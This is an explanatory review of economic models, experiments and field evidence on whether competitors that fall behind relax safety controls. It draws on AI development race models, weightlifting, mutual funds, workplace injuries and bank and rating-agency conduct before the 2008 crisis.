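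Similar technology makes a race more likely. A head start is valuable only if both products are safe, since otherwise there is no competitor to keep out in the second period. When the risks are perfectly correlated, if one product is safe, the other is too. At a 55 percent risk, perfect correlation raises the value of a head start from $8.2 million to about $11.3 million. That exceeds the expected loss, so both firms release early regardless of what each expects the other to do.

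However, similar technology also gives a firm a reason to wait, because a rival's release shows whether the firm's own product is safe. This matters most when private testing is unreliable. If the risks are perfectly correlated and a test catches only 75 percent of unsafe products, one firm releases early and the other waits at a 61 percent risk. At 63 percent, neither releases early because each would rather let the other take the risk, even though the two would earn more together if one of them did.

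A stronger first-mover advantage generally pushes firms to release early, while a higher risk pushes them to wait. When the risk is high enough, neither firm releases early, however large the first-mover advantage is.

The firms in the model start level, so a firm that relaxes its testing does so because it fears falling behind, not because it already has. A firm can also keep its controls and fall behind by choice, letting its rival release first. An outsider who knew only which firm released last could not tell whether it had chosen to wait or had tried to hurry and failed.

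### Followers that race and leaders that pause

A follower may race because it can do so without adding to the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of that research, so until the follower catches up, it can develop at full speed and raise its profits without increasing the risk.

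In the equilibrium where the leader may pause, it can let the follower catch up, after which both advance no faster than safety research does. The follower's speed helps make this possible, because a leader has less reason to wait for a slow rival. Racing here means developing quickly, which a follower could do without dropping any of its tests.

Whether the leader pauses depends on the risk and on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Both firms race if the risk is low, but racing forever is no longer an equilibrium if the risk is high. In between, racing throughout and pausing are both possible. In one numerical case from this middle range, a leader that slows down temporarily while its rival never stops racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout, so it keeps racing. It would prefer to pause if it expected the rival to slow down too.

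Secrecy can make pausing harder to sustain, because a firm that spends months developing a model internally can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain a pause only if the delay between development and release is short enough.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related race in which a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, neither goes beyond a definite limit. If the news arrives too slowly, it is possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. This happens in every equilibrium if each firm thinks it too likely that its rival will race no matter what. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that a joint slowdown would be better but an agreement would be hard to enforce.

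Better monitoring does not always help. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Very fast detection removes that problem.

A firm that is far behind may also give up. Fudenberg and Koh note that older models of patent races include laggards who become discouraged. A firm that has given up has little reason to drop its safety controls to move faster, because it no longer expects to gain anything from speed.

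### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the incentive to race comes from the chance of commercial leadership. The model has three identical labs that each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

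When the labs race, they spend half their computing power on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

To explain the difference, Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab this hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, made up of:

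- 0.25 percent because the lab prefers to receive its profits sooner
- 0.50 percent because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates
- 7.5 percent because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the prize

Under the common rule, only the 0.25 percent remains. The prize therefore accounts for most of the hurdle, but its share of the extra catastrophe risk is less clear. If labs still ignore most of the danger they create, removing the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap between a 75 percent and a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If they already count all the danger from their own research, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average of these two shares is 65 percent, but it falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25 percent instead of 75.

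These numbers describe a scenario and were not measured at real companies. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The 7.5 percent is therefore the value needed to explain the assumed speed.

In Gan's model, more unequal returns make every lab race harder, including those that are not behind. The main case assumes that the winner's prize is half of the industry's eventual value and that the labs share the rest equally. If the prize is a quarter, racing labs cut their research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If it is three-quarters, research rises to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 81 percent.

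More labs also mean a faster race. Two labs spend 11 percent of their computing power on research, three spend 50 percent, and four or five reach the maximum. If only one of three labs slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57 percent, achieving about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it applied to all three.

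Because the three labs are identical, none of these figures is for a laggard, but Gan's formula for the prize can be applied to unequal labs. Arriving a month earlier raises the expected payoff by about 2.5 percent for a lab with a one-in-three chance of winning, 2.1 percent for a leader with a 55 percent chance, and 1.6 percent for a laggard with a 10 percent chance. By this measure, a serious contender has more reason to hurry than a lab that is far behind.

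### Which firms have a reason to cut safety

The models disagree about laggards mainly because they make different assumptions about luck, information and what a control costs.

| Assumption | Who has a reason to relax controls or speed up |
|---|---|
| Only a high score pays, and dropping controls makes results more variable | The laggard |
| Only a high score pays, and controls cost speed | Both, and most of all a firm just short of the winning score |
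| Firms share returns in proportion to their scores, and controls improve the average result | Neither |
| Firms share returns in proportion to their scores, and controls cost speed | Both |
| Luck plays no part, and firms know each other's capabilities | Both when the lead is small; the follower cuts more, but only the leader's cuts cause danger |
| Luck plays no part, and each firm knows only its own capability | Weaker firms more than stronger ones |
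| Equal firms face a first-mover advantage larger than the expected loss from early release | Both |
| Equal firms face a first-mover advantage between half the expected loss and all of it | Both or neither, depending on what each expects of the other |
| A rival's release reveals more than a firm's own tests | Often only one firm, while the other waits; sometimes neither |
| Only the most advanced system is dangerous | The follower speeds up until it draws level; the leader may pause if the danger is high enough |

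## Experiments and field studies of competitors who fall behind

In race models, a competitor who falls behind can have several reasons to take more risk, but the models cannot show how often people act on them. Researchers have looked for evidence among paid volunteers, weightlifters and fund managers, and in the records of companies with poor profits or heavy debts. Some of these studies examine competitors who are behind their rivals, while others examine those who are short of money or face more rivals than before. The claim about laggards concerns only the first group.

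### A laboratory race between two companies

The most direct test is the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, who recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against another participant's company. The rules were:

1. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
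2. Each round paid a small sum. Unsafe paid 1.4 units more than Safe whatever the other player chose, and 100 units were worth £2.
3. After each round, players saw both companies' moves, progress and accumulated risk.
4. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.
5. The player with more steps won 100 units. If the players tied, they split the prize.
6. The winner, or both players after a tie, then faced a possible setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

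When the maximum risk was 60 percent, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general appetite for risk to predict how often they played Unsafe. The results supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. Their appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, did not predict their moves.

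The researchers added the group with a 10 percent maximum later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That suggests people do respond to risk when it is low enough. But this group and the one with a 60 percent maximum played on different dates and differed in other ways. For example, 69 percent of the later group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the other.

The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis done after these failures. Searching a dataset for patterns will turn up some that arose by chance, so such a result needs a new experiment to confirm it.

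### How much difference did falling behind make?

The exploratory analysis used logistic regression on 2,888 decisions to estimate how each circumstance changes the odds of an Unsafe choice (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe). In the fullest version, the coefficient on a player's lead was -0.296, so each extra step of lead cut the odds by about 26 percent. A player who would choose Unsafe 58 percent of the time when level (58 percent was the average across the experiment) would choose it about 51 percent of the time when one step ahead and 65 percent when one step behind.

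The statistical support for this is thin. The p-value was 0.048, so a result at least this strong would occur about 5 percent of the time if position made no difference. When Fernández Domingos and Han left each player's first-round choice out of the regression, the coefficient fell to -0.238 and the p-value rose to 0.113, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Both coefficients also apply only after a round in which both players chose Safe. The regression includes interaction terms, which let the effect of a lead depend on what the players did last. The most important of these is 0.466, for players who had just chosen Unsafe. Adding the terms together gives a different effect for each situation:

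| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | 26% lower |
| The player chose Safe, the opponent Unsafe | 8% lower |
| The player chose Unsafe, the opponent Safe | 19% higher |
| Both players chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

After an Unsafe move, the player in front was more likely to repeat it than the player behind. The evidence that the effect of a lead depends on the player's last move (the 0.466 term, p = 0.011) is stronger than the evidence for the effect in the first row. Because participants chose Unsafe more often than Safe, the bottom two rows apply to more of the decisions. In simpler versions without interactions, each step of lead raised the odds of Unsafe by 7 to 11 percent, but neither estimate was significant at the 0.05 level.

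The opponent's last move was a stronger predictor. In the simpler versions of the model, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the opponent had played it. In the fullest version, the odds rose by 84 percent for a player who had just played Safe and was neither ahead nor behind. But this result was also weaker in the preregistered type of model, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. There the odds rose by about 33 percent, with a p-value of 0.057.

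Retaliation and catching up are hard to separate in this game, because a player can fall behind only by choosing Safe while the opponent chooses Unsafe. A cleaner test would give some players a head start at random, so that being behind would not depend on either player's earlier choices.

The finding that winners played Unsafe more often than losers is weak evidence of how leaders behave. Both players in a race play the same number of rounds, so the one with more Unsafe moves always finishes ahead.

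The rules also gave a losing player a reason to play Unsafe besides catching up, because only winners and tied players risked a setback. Suppose the opponent plays Unsafe in every round. Over an average race of nine rounds, a player who always chooses Safe earns 5.4 units. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on earns 16.6 units, finishes half a step behind and faces no risk of a setback. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, losing this way pays better than matching the opponent from the start. A company that falls behind has no such protection, since an accident can ruin it whether or not it wins.

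The word "drives" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. It gives weak evidence that falling behind tempts people who have so far played safe to make an unsafe move, and no evidence that players who were behind took more risks overall. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves caution that the associations do not establish cause and effect.

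### Weightlifters just behind the leaders

Weightlifting competitions provide a much larger test, and lifters' careers are at stake. Each lifter gets three attempts at each of two lifts and announces the weight before every attempt. Only the heaviest successful attempt at each lift counts. A heavier weight is a bigger gamble because it adds more to the score if the lifter succeeds and nothing if the lifter fails.

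*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes who competed in the Olympic Games and World and European championships from 1990 to 2006. A typical athlete moved up or down by about six places during a competition, so the researchers could compare the same person at different ranks on the same day.

Athletes took more risk as they dropped from first place to sixth. Below sixth they took less, and below seventeenth they behaved much like the leader. In sixth place, an athlete attempted at least 1.8 kg more than in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. That estimate corrects for the effect of earlier attempts on both an athlete's rank and the next weight announced. Simpler comparisons give a difference of 0.65 to 0.89 kg. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage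 points, so even an extra 1.8 kg raised the chance of failure by only about 2 points.

The biggest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth, where an athlete just misses a medal. Athletes with a rival close ahead and nobody close behind attempted 1.2 kg more than those with rivals close on both sides, while athletes with a rival close behind and nobody close ahead attempted 1.2 kg less. These results fit the prediction that the pressure is greatest just short of the prize.

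Genakos and Pagliero also found that leaders performed worse. At any given weight, athletes were at least 10 percent more likely to succeed when they were sixth than when they were first, probably because they felt less pressure. Leaders took less risk but failed more often, so anyone who measured risk-taking by counting failures, as accident studies often do, would have wrongly concluded that leaders took more risk.

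The weightlifting study measures being behind more cleanly than any of the other field studies. But a lifter who fails harms nobody else and has not skipped a safety check. The pattern may also not hold in every sport. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* studied professional teams in a natural experiment and found no support for the prediction that those behind take more risk in the final stage.

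### Fund managers at mid-year

Mutual funds compete on their results for the calendar year. Investors put a disproportionate share of new money into the top performers, and managers earn fees on all the money they hold. A manager who is behind in June might therefore take more risk to try to catch up by the end of the year.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, examined 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year then increased the volatility of their returns more than winning funds did. For some years this was the standard evidence that falling behind leads professionals to take risks.

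The evidence came from monthly returns, which provide only a few observations per half-year. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns, and the difference between losers and winners disappeared. Each day's return is partly correlated with the next day's, which had biased the volatility estimates based on monthly returns.

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, used daily data on a much larger sample of 58,419 yearly fund records from 1999 to 2022. They compared the top and bottom fifths at mid-year with the funds in between. Leading funds cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than the middle group, and trailing funds by 0.34 points more. Both differences are small compared with the average fund's volatility of 20 percent. But the trailing funds cut risk when the tournament argument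 predicts they would raise it, and those furthest behind cut it the most.

Trailing funds became more cautious, which Chen and colleagues had not expected. In their model, every fund takes as much risk as it can from the start, because each has several rivals and one of them is likely to get lucky. A trailing fund therefore can't add risk later, and only a leader whose lead is large enough to protect reduces its risk. Leaders did behave this way. Each extra percentage point of lead was associated with a further cut in volatility of about 0.63 points, and leaders cut risk more sharply as the end of the year approached. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers of trailing funds may have become cautious because they feared losing their jobs.

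The same fear could restrain managers at an AI company that has fallen behind, if they expect to be blamed for an accident but not for a slow year. If a leading company tightens its controls once it is comfortably ahead, its competitors will look lax by comparison even if they have changed nothing. Researchers who compare companies' controls at only one point in time therefore can't tell whether the leader tightened its controls or the laggards relaxed theirs.

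### Companies with poor results

Corporate accounting is a closer parallel to relaxing safety controls than sport or fund management, because it has rules and audits meant to stop managers from misleading investors. Athletes and fund managers choose how much to gamble but usually have no such control to remove. In *Financial Misrepresentation, Executive Compensation, and Firm Performance*, Harris and Bromiley (2005) used a US government list of companies that had corrected their accounts between 1997 and mid-2002 because of irregularities. They paired 435 of these companies with others of similar size in the same industry, and compared each company's return on assets (profit divided by assets) with its industry's average and with its own return the year before.

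Companies further below their industry's average were more likely to misreport. The base rate was about 9 percent over five years, according to Claims Journal (2007), but the predicted chance was over 40 percent for a company whose return on assets was 50 percentage points below the average. If the rest of the industry earns 5 cents on each dollar of assets, such a company loses 45 cents. The risk rose steeply only once a company was more than about 20 points below its industry's average. A company that far below is usually losing money, so the study's strongest result may be about being close to failure rather than being behind.

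How far a company had fallen below its own previous results made no significant difference to its chance of misreporting. This gives some support to the claim about laggards, because it suggests that managers react more to their competitors' results than to their own decline. But companies that had greatly improved on the previous year were also more likely to misreport. The predicted chance was over 35 percent for a company whose return had risen by 40 percentage points. Harris and Bromiley suspect that managers felt pressure to repeat an exceptional year. Some managers may also have already begun to inflate their profits, which would make the year look exceptional.

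The risk also depended on the chief executive's pay. It stayed low at most levels of stock options but reached 21 percent when options made up more than about three-quarters of pay. Boards do not seem to have offset these pressures. Harris told the University of Virginia that having more outside directors, or separating the roles of chair and chief executive, did nothing to prevent the cheating.

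Only about one in ten of the corrections involved fraud, according to Claims Journal, so many may have been honest mistakes. A badly run company could easily have both low profits and a weak accounting department. Even deliberate misreporting only hides that a company is behind, while skipping a month of tests might help it catch up.

### Companies short of money

Workplace safety is a closer parallel to AI safety controls. Companies pay for training, maintenance and supervision now and benefit later from having fewer accidents. Those benefits are hard to see in a budget, so the spending is easy to cut when money is tight.

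Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, linked US injury records for individual workplaces to the accounts of their parent companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the following year rose by about 5.6 percent of the average rate. Injuries that kept the employee off work for at least a day rose by 6.5 percent. These effects are larger than earlier estimates of how much safety inspections with penalties reduce injuries.

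Debt and injuries could still have a common cause, such as bad management. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007–08, and large swings in the price of oil. Injuries generally fell at companies that gained cash and rose at those that lost it, especially if they were already heavily in debt. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce a company's injury rate by 8 to 12 percent. A single hidden cause is unlikely to explain the same pattern in three unrelated events.

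Cohn and Wardlaw discuss contrary evidence from an earlier study by Filer and Golbe, who found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. That study had a small sample and did not compare the same workplaces over time. Violations are also a different measure from injuries, since a company can save on training without breaking a rule. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) is consistent with the injury data, finding that safety got worse after companies broke the terms of their loans and their creditors gained more control.

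The injury studies are the strongest studies of companies and their controls, but they measure shortage of money rather than competitive rank. A market leader can be deeply in debt, and a laggard may have a rich parent company. Cohn and Wardlaw mention BP, one of the world's largest oil companies, where an explosion at a Texas refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. Judging by these studies, an AI developer's cash may matter as well as its rank. A laggard with years of funding may be more likely to keep its controls than one that has to impress investors within months.

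Profit targets can also create pressure. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found injury rates 12 percent higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, according to the public-health blog The Pump Handle. The likely reasons are heavier workloads and cuts in spending on maintenance and training. Like Madsen's airlines, these companies were close to a goal and reached it, so investors who looked only at profits would not have seen a problem.

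### Companies with more rivals

The vehicle-inspection studies, *Customer-Driven Misconduct* by Bennett and co-authors and the later one from Chile, instead measure how many rivals a station faces. The control is the inspection itself, and stations can relax it to keep customers. In that respect, these studies are closer to the claim about firms that fall behind than the injury studies are.

But counting rivals does not show which stations were behind. The Chilean stations loosened their standards as soon as competition arrived, which looks more like fear of losing customers than a response to having lost them. Researchers could use inspection records to rank the stations in each area by their share of customers before a competitor opened, then check whether the smaller ones became more lenient than the market leader.

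## Banks and rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis

Some records from the 2008 financial crisis show which banks had fallen behind their rivals. Regulators, legislators and one of the banks later published what managers had thought of their bank's position and how they responded.

In the early 2000s, US lenders made more and more subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records. Banks pooled these loans into securities that paid investors from the borrowers' repayments, then pooled many of those securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). CDOs are divided into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche earns the most interest and takes the first losses. The top, or super-senior, tranche loses money only after losses have wiped out the tranches below it. Rating agencies gave super-senior tranches their highest grade, AAA.

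### UBS and its gap in fixed income

The Swiss bank UBS was the world's largest wealth manager, but its investment bank trailed in fixed income, the business of trading and packaging bonds and loans. According to UBS's April 2008 report to shareholders on its losses, excerpted by the finance blog The Recapitulator (2008), managers recognised in 2005 that fixed income was the investment bank's biggest competitive gap and that UBS had been losing ground there since 2002. An outside consultant compared UBS with the top three firms in each product and recommended investing in several areas, including subprime mortgage securities, to close the gaps. The consultant did not consider how much risk the bank could bear.

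In March 2006 UBS's investment bank presented a plan that included a new group for securitised products and an expansion of structured credit and high-yield loans, according to *The Current Financial Crisis* (Blundell-Wignall, Atkinson and Lee, 2008). UBS managers had watched Citigroup and others grow quickly in the same business.

UBS's largest losses came from a New York desk that never had more than about 40 people. The desk built CDOs and sold the lower tranches, but the super-senior tranches paid so little interest that few investors wanted them. It kept those and bought more. UBS eventually held $50 billion of them, including $20.8 billion from third parties, according to shareholder report figures quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

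The trade made money because UBS lent to its own desks at low rates. For example, a desk that borrowed $50 billion at 5 percent and bought tranches yielding 5.2 percent would earn $100 million a year. If the tranches lost 10 percent of their value, the desk would lose $5 billion, or fifty years of that income.

UBS insured many of these positions against only the first losses, up to 2 to 4 percent of their value, because past price movements suggested that this was enough. If a $100 million tranche lost 30 percent of its value, the insurance would pay $2–4 million and UBS would lose the other $26–28 million. But the bank's systems treated such positions as fully hedged, so the main risk reports omitted them.

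### The limits that came late

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed UBS's account of what went wrong at the bank. Senior managers had discussed limits on the growth of the balance sheet since 2005, but UBS introduced no hard limits until mid-2007. In March 2007 a group risk committee rejected a request for them. Around the same time, the bank's own analysts were warning about subprime mortgages while its mortgage and CDO teams were asking for higher risk limits, according to the Risk.net article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

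UBS's pricing of internal funding is better evidence for the claim that firms relax controls when they fall behind. A bank can discourage risky or hard-to-sell investments by charging a desk more to finance them. UBS charged every business the same, on more generous terms than its competitors. The Commission found that it did this partly to support the investment bank's growth. UBS therefore lacked a control that its competitors seem to have applied more strongly, partly because it wanted to catch up.

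The timing fits the catch-up explanation less well, because the funding terms originated earlier in the bank's history and had hardly changed since 2004, before the consultant's review. While trying to catch up, UBS also stayed cautious in other areas, repeatedly refusing requests for higher risk limits and turning down some loans for highly indebted companies. The Commission found no evidence that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for bonuses. It accepted the lack of balance-sheet limits as a legitimate business judgement, but concluded that UBS had broken banking law by failing to assess and limit its mortgage risks properly.

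For the most part, UBS kept its controls but let a business outgrow them. Staff often sought approval for a CDO hedge after the bank had bought or kept the securities, which left the reviewers little to decide. A fuller review of the whole business might have set a ceiling, but UBS was still preparing that review in mid-2007. There was also some corner-cutting. Traders found the checks tedious and obstructive, and the Commission thought controllers tended to carry them out as quickly and sparingly as possible.

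Poor management also explains part of this. UBS had moved some of its most experienced people to Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house hedge fund that it closed in May 2007. According to an account in CFO magazine, the fund also distracted senior managers while the investment bank was expanding quickly. UBS might have run its CDO desk badly even if it had been first in the market.

### Rivals that went first and rivals that stopped

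Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, two of the firms UBS wanted to catch up with, took the same risks by keeping super-senior tranches. The Commission thought the CDO business could continue towards the end of the boom only because banks like these were willing to keep them.

Blundell-Wignall and colleagues explain Citigroup's expansion mainly by regulation. International rules required banks to hold capital against mortgages on their balance sheets, at a risk weight of 50 percent, but not against mortgages they had moved into certain outside vehicles. New rules, published in 2004 but not yet in force, were expected to cut the weight to 15–20 percent for banks like Citigroup. A bank could lower its average weight to about 17 percent without waiting for the new rules if it kept a third of its mortgages and moved the rest out. At the end of 2007, Citigroup had $313.5 billion on its balance sheet and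 $600.9 billion outside it, almost exactly a one-third to two-thirds split. A bank comfortably ahead of its competitors would have had just as strong a motive to do this.

Falling behind also cannot explain when the boom began. UBS had been falling behind since 2002, but banks' issues of mortgage securities rose sharply only after 2004, when several US and international rules changed. In an earlier paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia, Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson argued that pressure for revenue led some boards to give less weight to risk, but that the rule changes were the deeper cause.

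Being behind its competitors may better explain why UBS kept investing in US housing for so long. While some competitors began to reduce their exposure in the third quarter of 2006, UBS kept more super-senior tranches in the first half of 2007, and its fixed-income managers were still planning for considerable growth that May.

Other banks that trailed made a different choice. JPMorgan ranked well below the leaders in CDOs. *Fool's Gold* (2009), by the journalist Gillian Tett, describes its managers trying to work out how competitors made money from super-senior tranches. They could not find a convincing answer, and the bank largely stayed out. Credit Suisse, UBS's closest Swiss rival, also fared much better than UBS early in the crisis, though it reported a loss for the first quarter of 2008.

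By mid-2008 UBS had written off about $42.8 billion, far more than most of its competitors. Roughly half of the losses came from super-senior tranches. The rest came from Dillon Read and from the unit that invested the bank's spare cash, and UBS's plan to catch up explains these losses less well.

The market's collapse ended the expansion before UBS's controls did. UBS introduced balance-sheet limits and risk-based funding charges in 2007, when it could no longer sell the securities near their old prices. In October 2008 the Swiss National Bank set up a fund to take over toxic assets from UBS, initially up to $60 billion and later $39.1 billion, according to Risk.net's *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*.

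UBS was slow to change its view of its growth plan. In its 2008 review, the bank found no "fundamental flaw" in its objectives, Lanka Business Online reported at the time. A later review concluded that UBS had not properly planned the growth of its investment bank and that this had contributed significantly to the losses, according to Swissinfo's *UBS reveals shortcomings during crisis*.

### Washington Mutual chooses riskier loans

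Washington Mutual (WaMu) was a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, making it the sixth-largest US depository institution. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, used it as the main case study of risky lending. In 2004 WaMu began making many more loans to people who would not previously have qualified. The next year it formally adopted a strategy of making riskier mortgages and selling many of them to investors. High-risk loans rose from 19 percent of its new lending in 2003 to 55 percent in 2006, according to HousingWire.

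By 2004 WaMu was already a leading mortgage lender, so it is hard to call it a laggard. Its strategy aimed at higher profit margins. WaMu earned several times as much from selling a subprime loan as from selling an ordinary fixed-rate one, so it had a reason to shift toward subprime loans even if no competitor was ahead of it.

The evidence that Washington Mutual (WaMu) relaxed its controls is much stronger than the evidence that UBS did. WaMu and its subprime subsidiary, Long Beach, accepted applications without verifying borrowers' incomes, steered people towards riskier loans, and approved mortgages that combined several kinds of risk. The lenders rewarded staff for the volume of high-risk loans they made, and paid loan officers extra for overcharging borrowers. Checks on borrowers seemed less necessary because investors would bear most of the loss if a mortgage defaulted after WaMu had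 sold it.

Unlike their counterparts at UBS, WaMu's top managers saw the danger early. In a 2005 email reported by HuffPost, chief executive Kerry Killinger told the chief risk officer that the housing market was the riskiest he had ever seen and that this usually meant a bubble. He nevertheless continued to push for more high-risk lending.

Two successive heads of risk at WaMu objected. The bank advertised its mortgages with the slogan "the power of yes". In *Statement of James G. Vanasek*, Vanasek (2010) told the Senate that he had answered this slogan at a 2004 management retreat, where he told thousands of colleagues that they also needed "the wisdom of no". He retired at the end of 2005. In *Statement of Ronald J. Cathcart*, Cathcart (2010) testified that management began to leave him out of important decisions as conditions worsened. In early 2008 Cathcart complained to the bank's regulator,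 the Office of Thrift Supervision, and WaMu dismissed him within weeks.

WaMu's regulator could have stopped the bank much sooner. From 2004 to 2008, its examiners repeatedly found serious problems with the bank's lending and risk management. WaMu promised to correct them but did not, which also counts as relaxing controls. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that the regulator took no action to enforce those promises until the bank was losing billions of dollars.

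House prices stopped rising in late 2006, and borrowers began to default in large numbers. Investors then stopped buying the loans, which left WaMu holding risks it had meant to pass on. In September 2008 depositors withdrew billions of dollars in a few days. The government closed the bank, which is still the largest to fail in US history, and sold it to JPMorgan for $1.9 billion.

### Countrywide copies its smaller competitors

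Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender in the United States, also loosened its standards. Its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, wanted to raise its market share to 30 percent. In a 2009 fraud complaint against Mozilo and two other executives, the US Securities and Exchange Commission described a policy of "matching", under which Countrywide would offer any kind of loan a competitor offered.

Under such a policy, the leader ends up with looser standards than most of the firms it copies. Suppose one small lender stops asking for proof of income, a second accepts borrowers with no deposit and a third lowers its minimum credit score. A leader that matches all three can lend nationwide to a borrower with no proof of income, no deposit and a low credit score.

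Firms that fall behind still matter in this account, because a small lender desperate for customers may be the first to drop a requirement. But most of the harm could come through the leader. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, competition from the follower reduces safety, but the leader causes the disaster.

Mozilo, like Killinger, had private doubts. In a 2006 email, he called one of Countrywide's subprime loans the most toxic product he had ever seen. Countrywide lost access to its usual funding in August 2007, and Bank of America bought it the following year. Mozilo and the other two executives settled the case in 2010 without admitting wrongdoing.

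### When new lenders arrive

If lenders copy one another, standards should fall faster in places where new competitors appear. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2008) tested this with data on US mortgage applications. It compared local markets partly by denial rate, the share of applications that lenders rejected. Denial rates can also fall because applicants have become safer, so the comparison had to account for differences in local economic conditions.

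Lending standards fell more in areas where lending grew faster and where lenders sold more of their mortgages to investors. The arrival of large new lenders lowered standards further. Lenders might choose to enter places where standards are already falling, but in a later working paper, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues ran tests meant to rule out this reverse causation and still found that entry had contributed to the decline.

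The published version by Dell'Ariccia and colleagues instead emphasized a link between the crisis and demand for credit. Where demand grew faster, lenders rejected a smaller share of applicants and paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the borrower's income. This held after the researchers controlled for house prices and other factors on the lenders' side. The evidence that booms loosen standards is therefore stronger than the evidence that new competitors loosen them.

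It is also unclear whether a lender new to an area counts as a laggard. It starts with no local customers, which puts it behind every other lender there. But a national lender that opens an office in another city may lead the market almost everywhere else.

### The established rating agencies loosened

Leaders and challengers are easier to tell apart in the credit rating market. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had dominated it for decades when Fitch, a much smaller agency, grew into a serious third competitor. If firms that fall behind relax their controls to catch up, Fitch's ratings should have become more generous while the two leaders' ratings held steady.

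Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, examined what happened to the leaders' ratings of companies and their bonds. Fitch grew more in some industries than in others, so they could compare the leaders' ratings where Fitch had a large share of the market with those where it had a small one. The leaders' ratings changed in three ways as Fitch gained ground:

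- Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings.
- Their ratings became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded on the bonds.
- Their ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

The ratings became less accurate, which suggests that the agencies were being more lenient or less careful. If the higher ratings had only reflected safer companies, ratings should have predicted defaults about as well as before.

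The likely reason is that the companies issuing the bonds pay for the ratings. An issuer that expects a poor grade can turn to a third agency if there is one, much as a Chilean car owner could go elsewhere once a new inspection station opened. An agency also gains less from a reputation for accuracy if it expects to lose much of its future business to a rival.

The two leading agencies relaxed their standards as Fitch, the challenger, grew, which is the opposite of what the claim about laggards predicts. But the comparison covers only the quality of the leaders' ratings, so it does not show that Fitch behaved any better. Fitch may have been lenient first, and the leaders may have followed.

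The result is also open to dispute. Becker and Milbourn write only that the decline coincided with Fitch's growth, and they offer several possible explanations. Fitch may have expanded most in industries where ratings were rising anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang found in 2015 that the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings disappeared once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries.

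Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson thought ratings suffered from too little competition of the right kind. They suggested requiring investors to obtain their own independent appraisals, which would bring in new firms whose customers want accuracy. This is compatible with the view that competition makes ratings worse, because more competitors can lower the quality of ratings when issuers pay for them and raise it when investors do.

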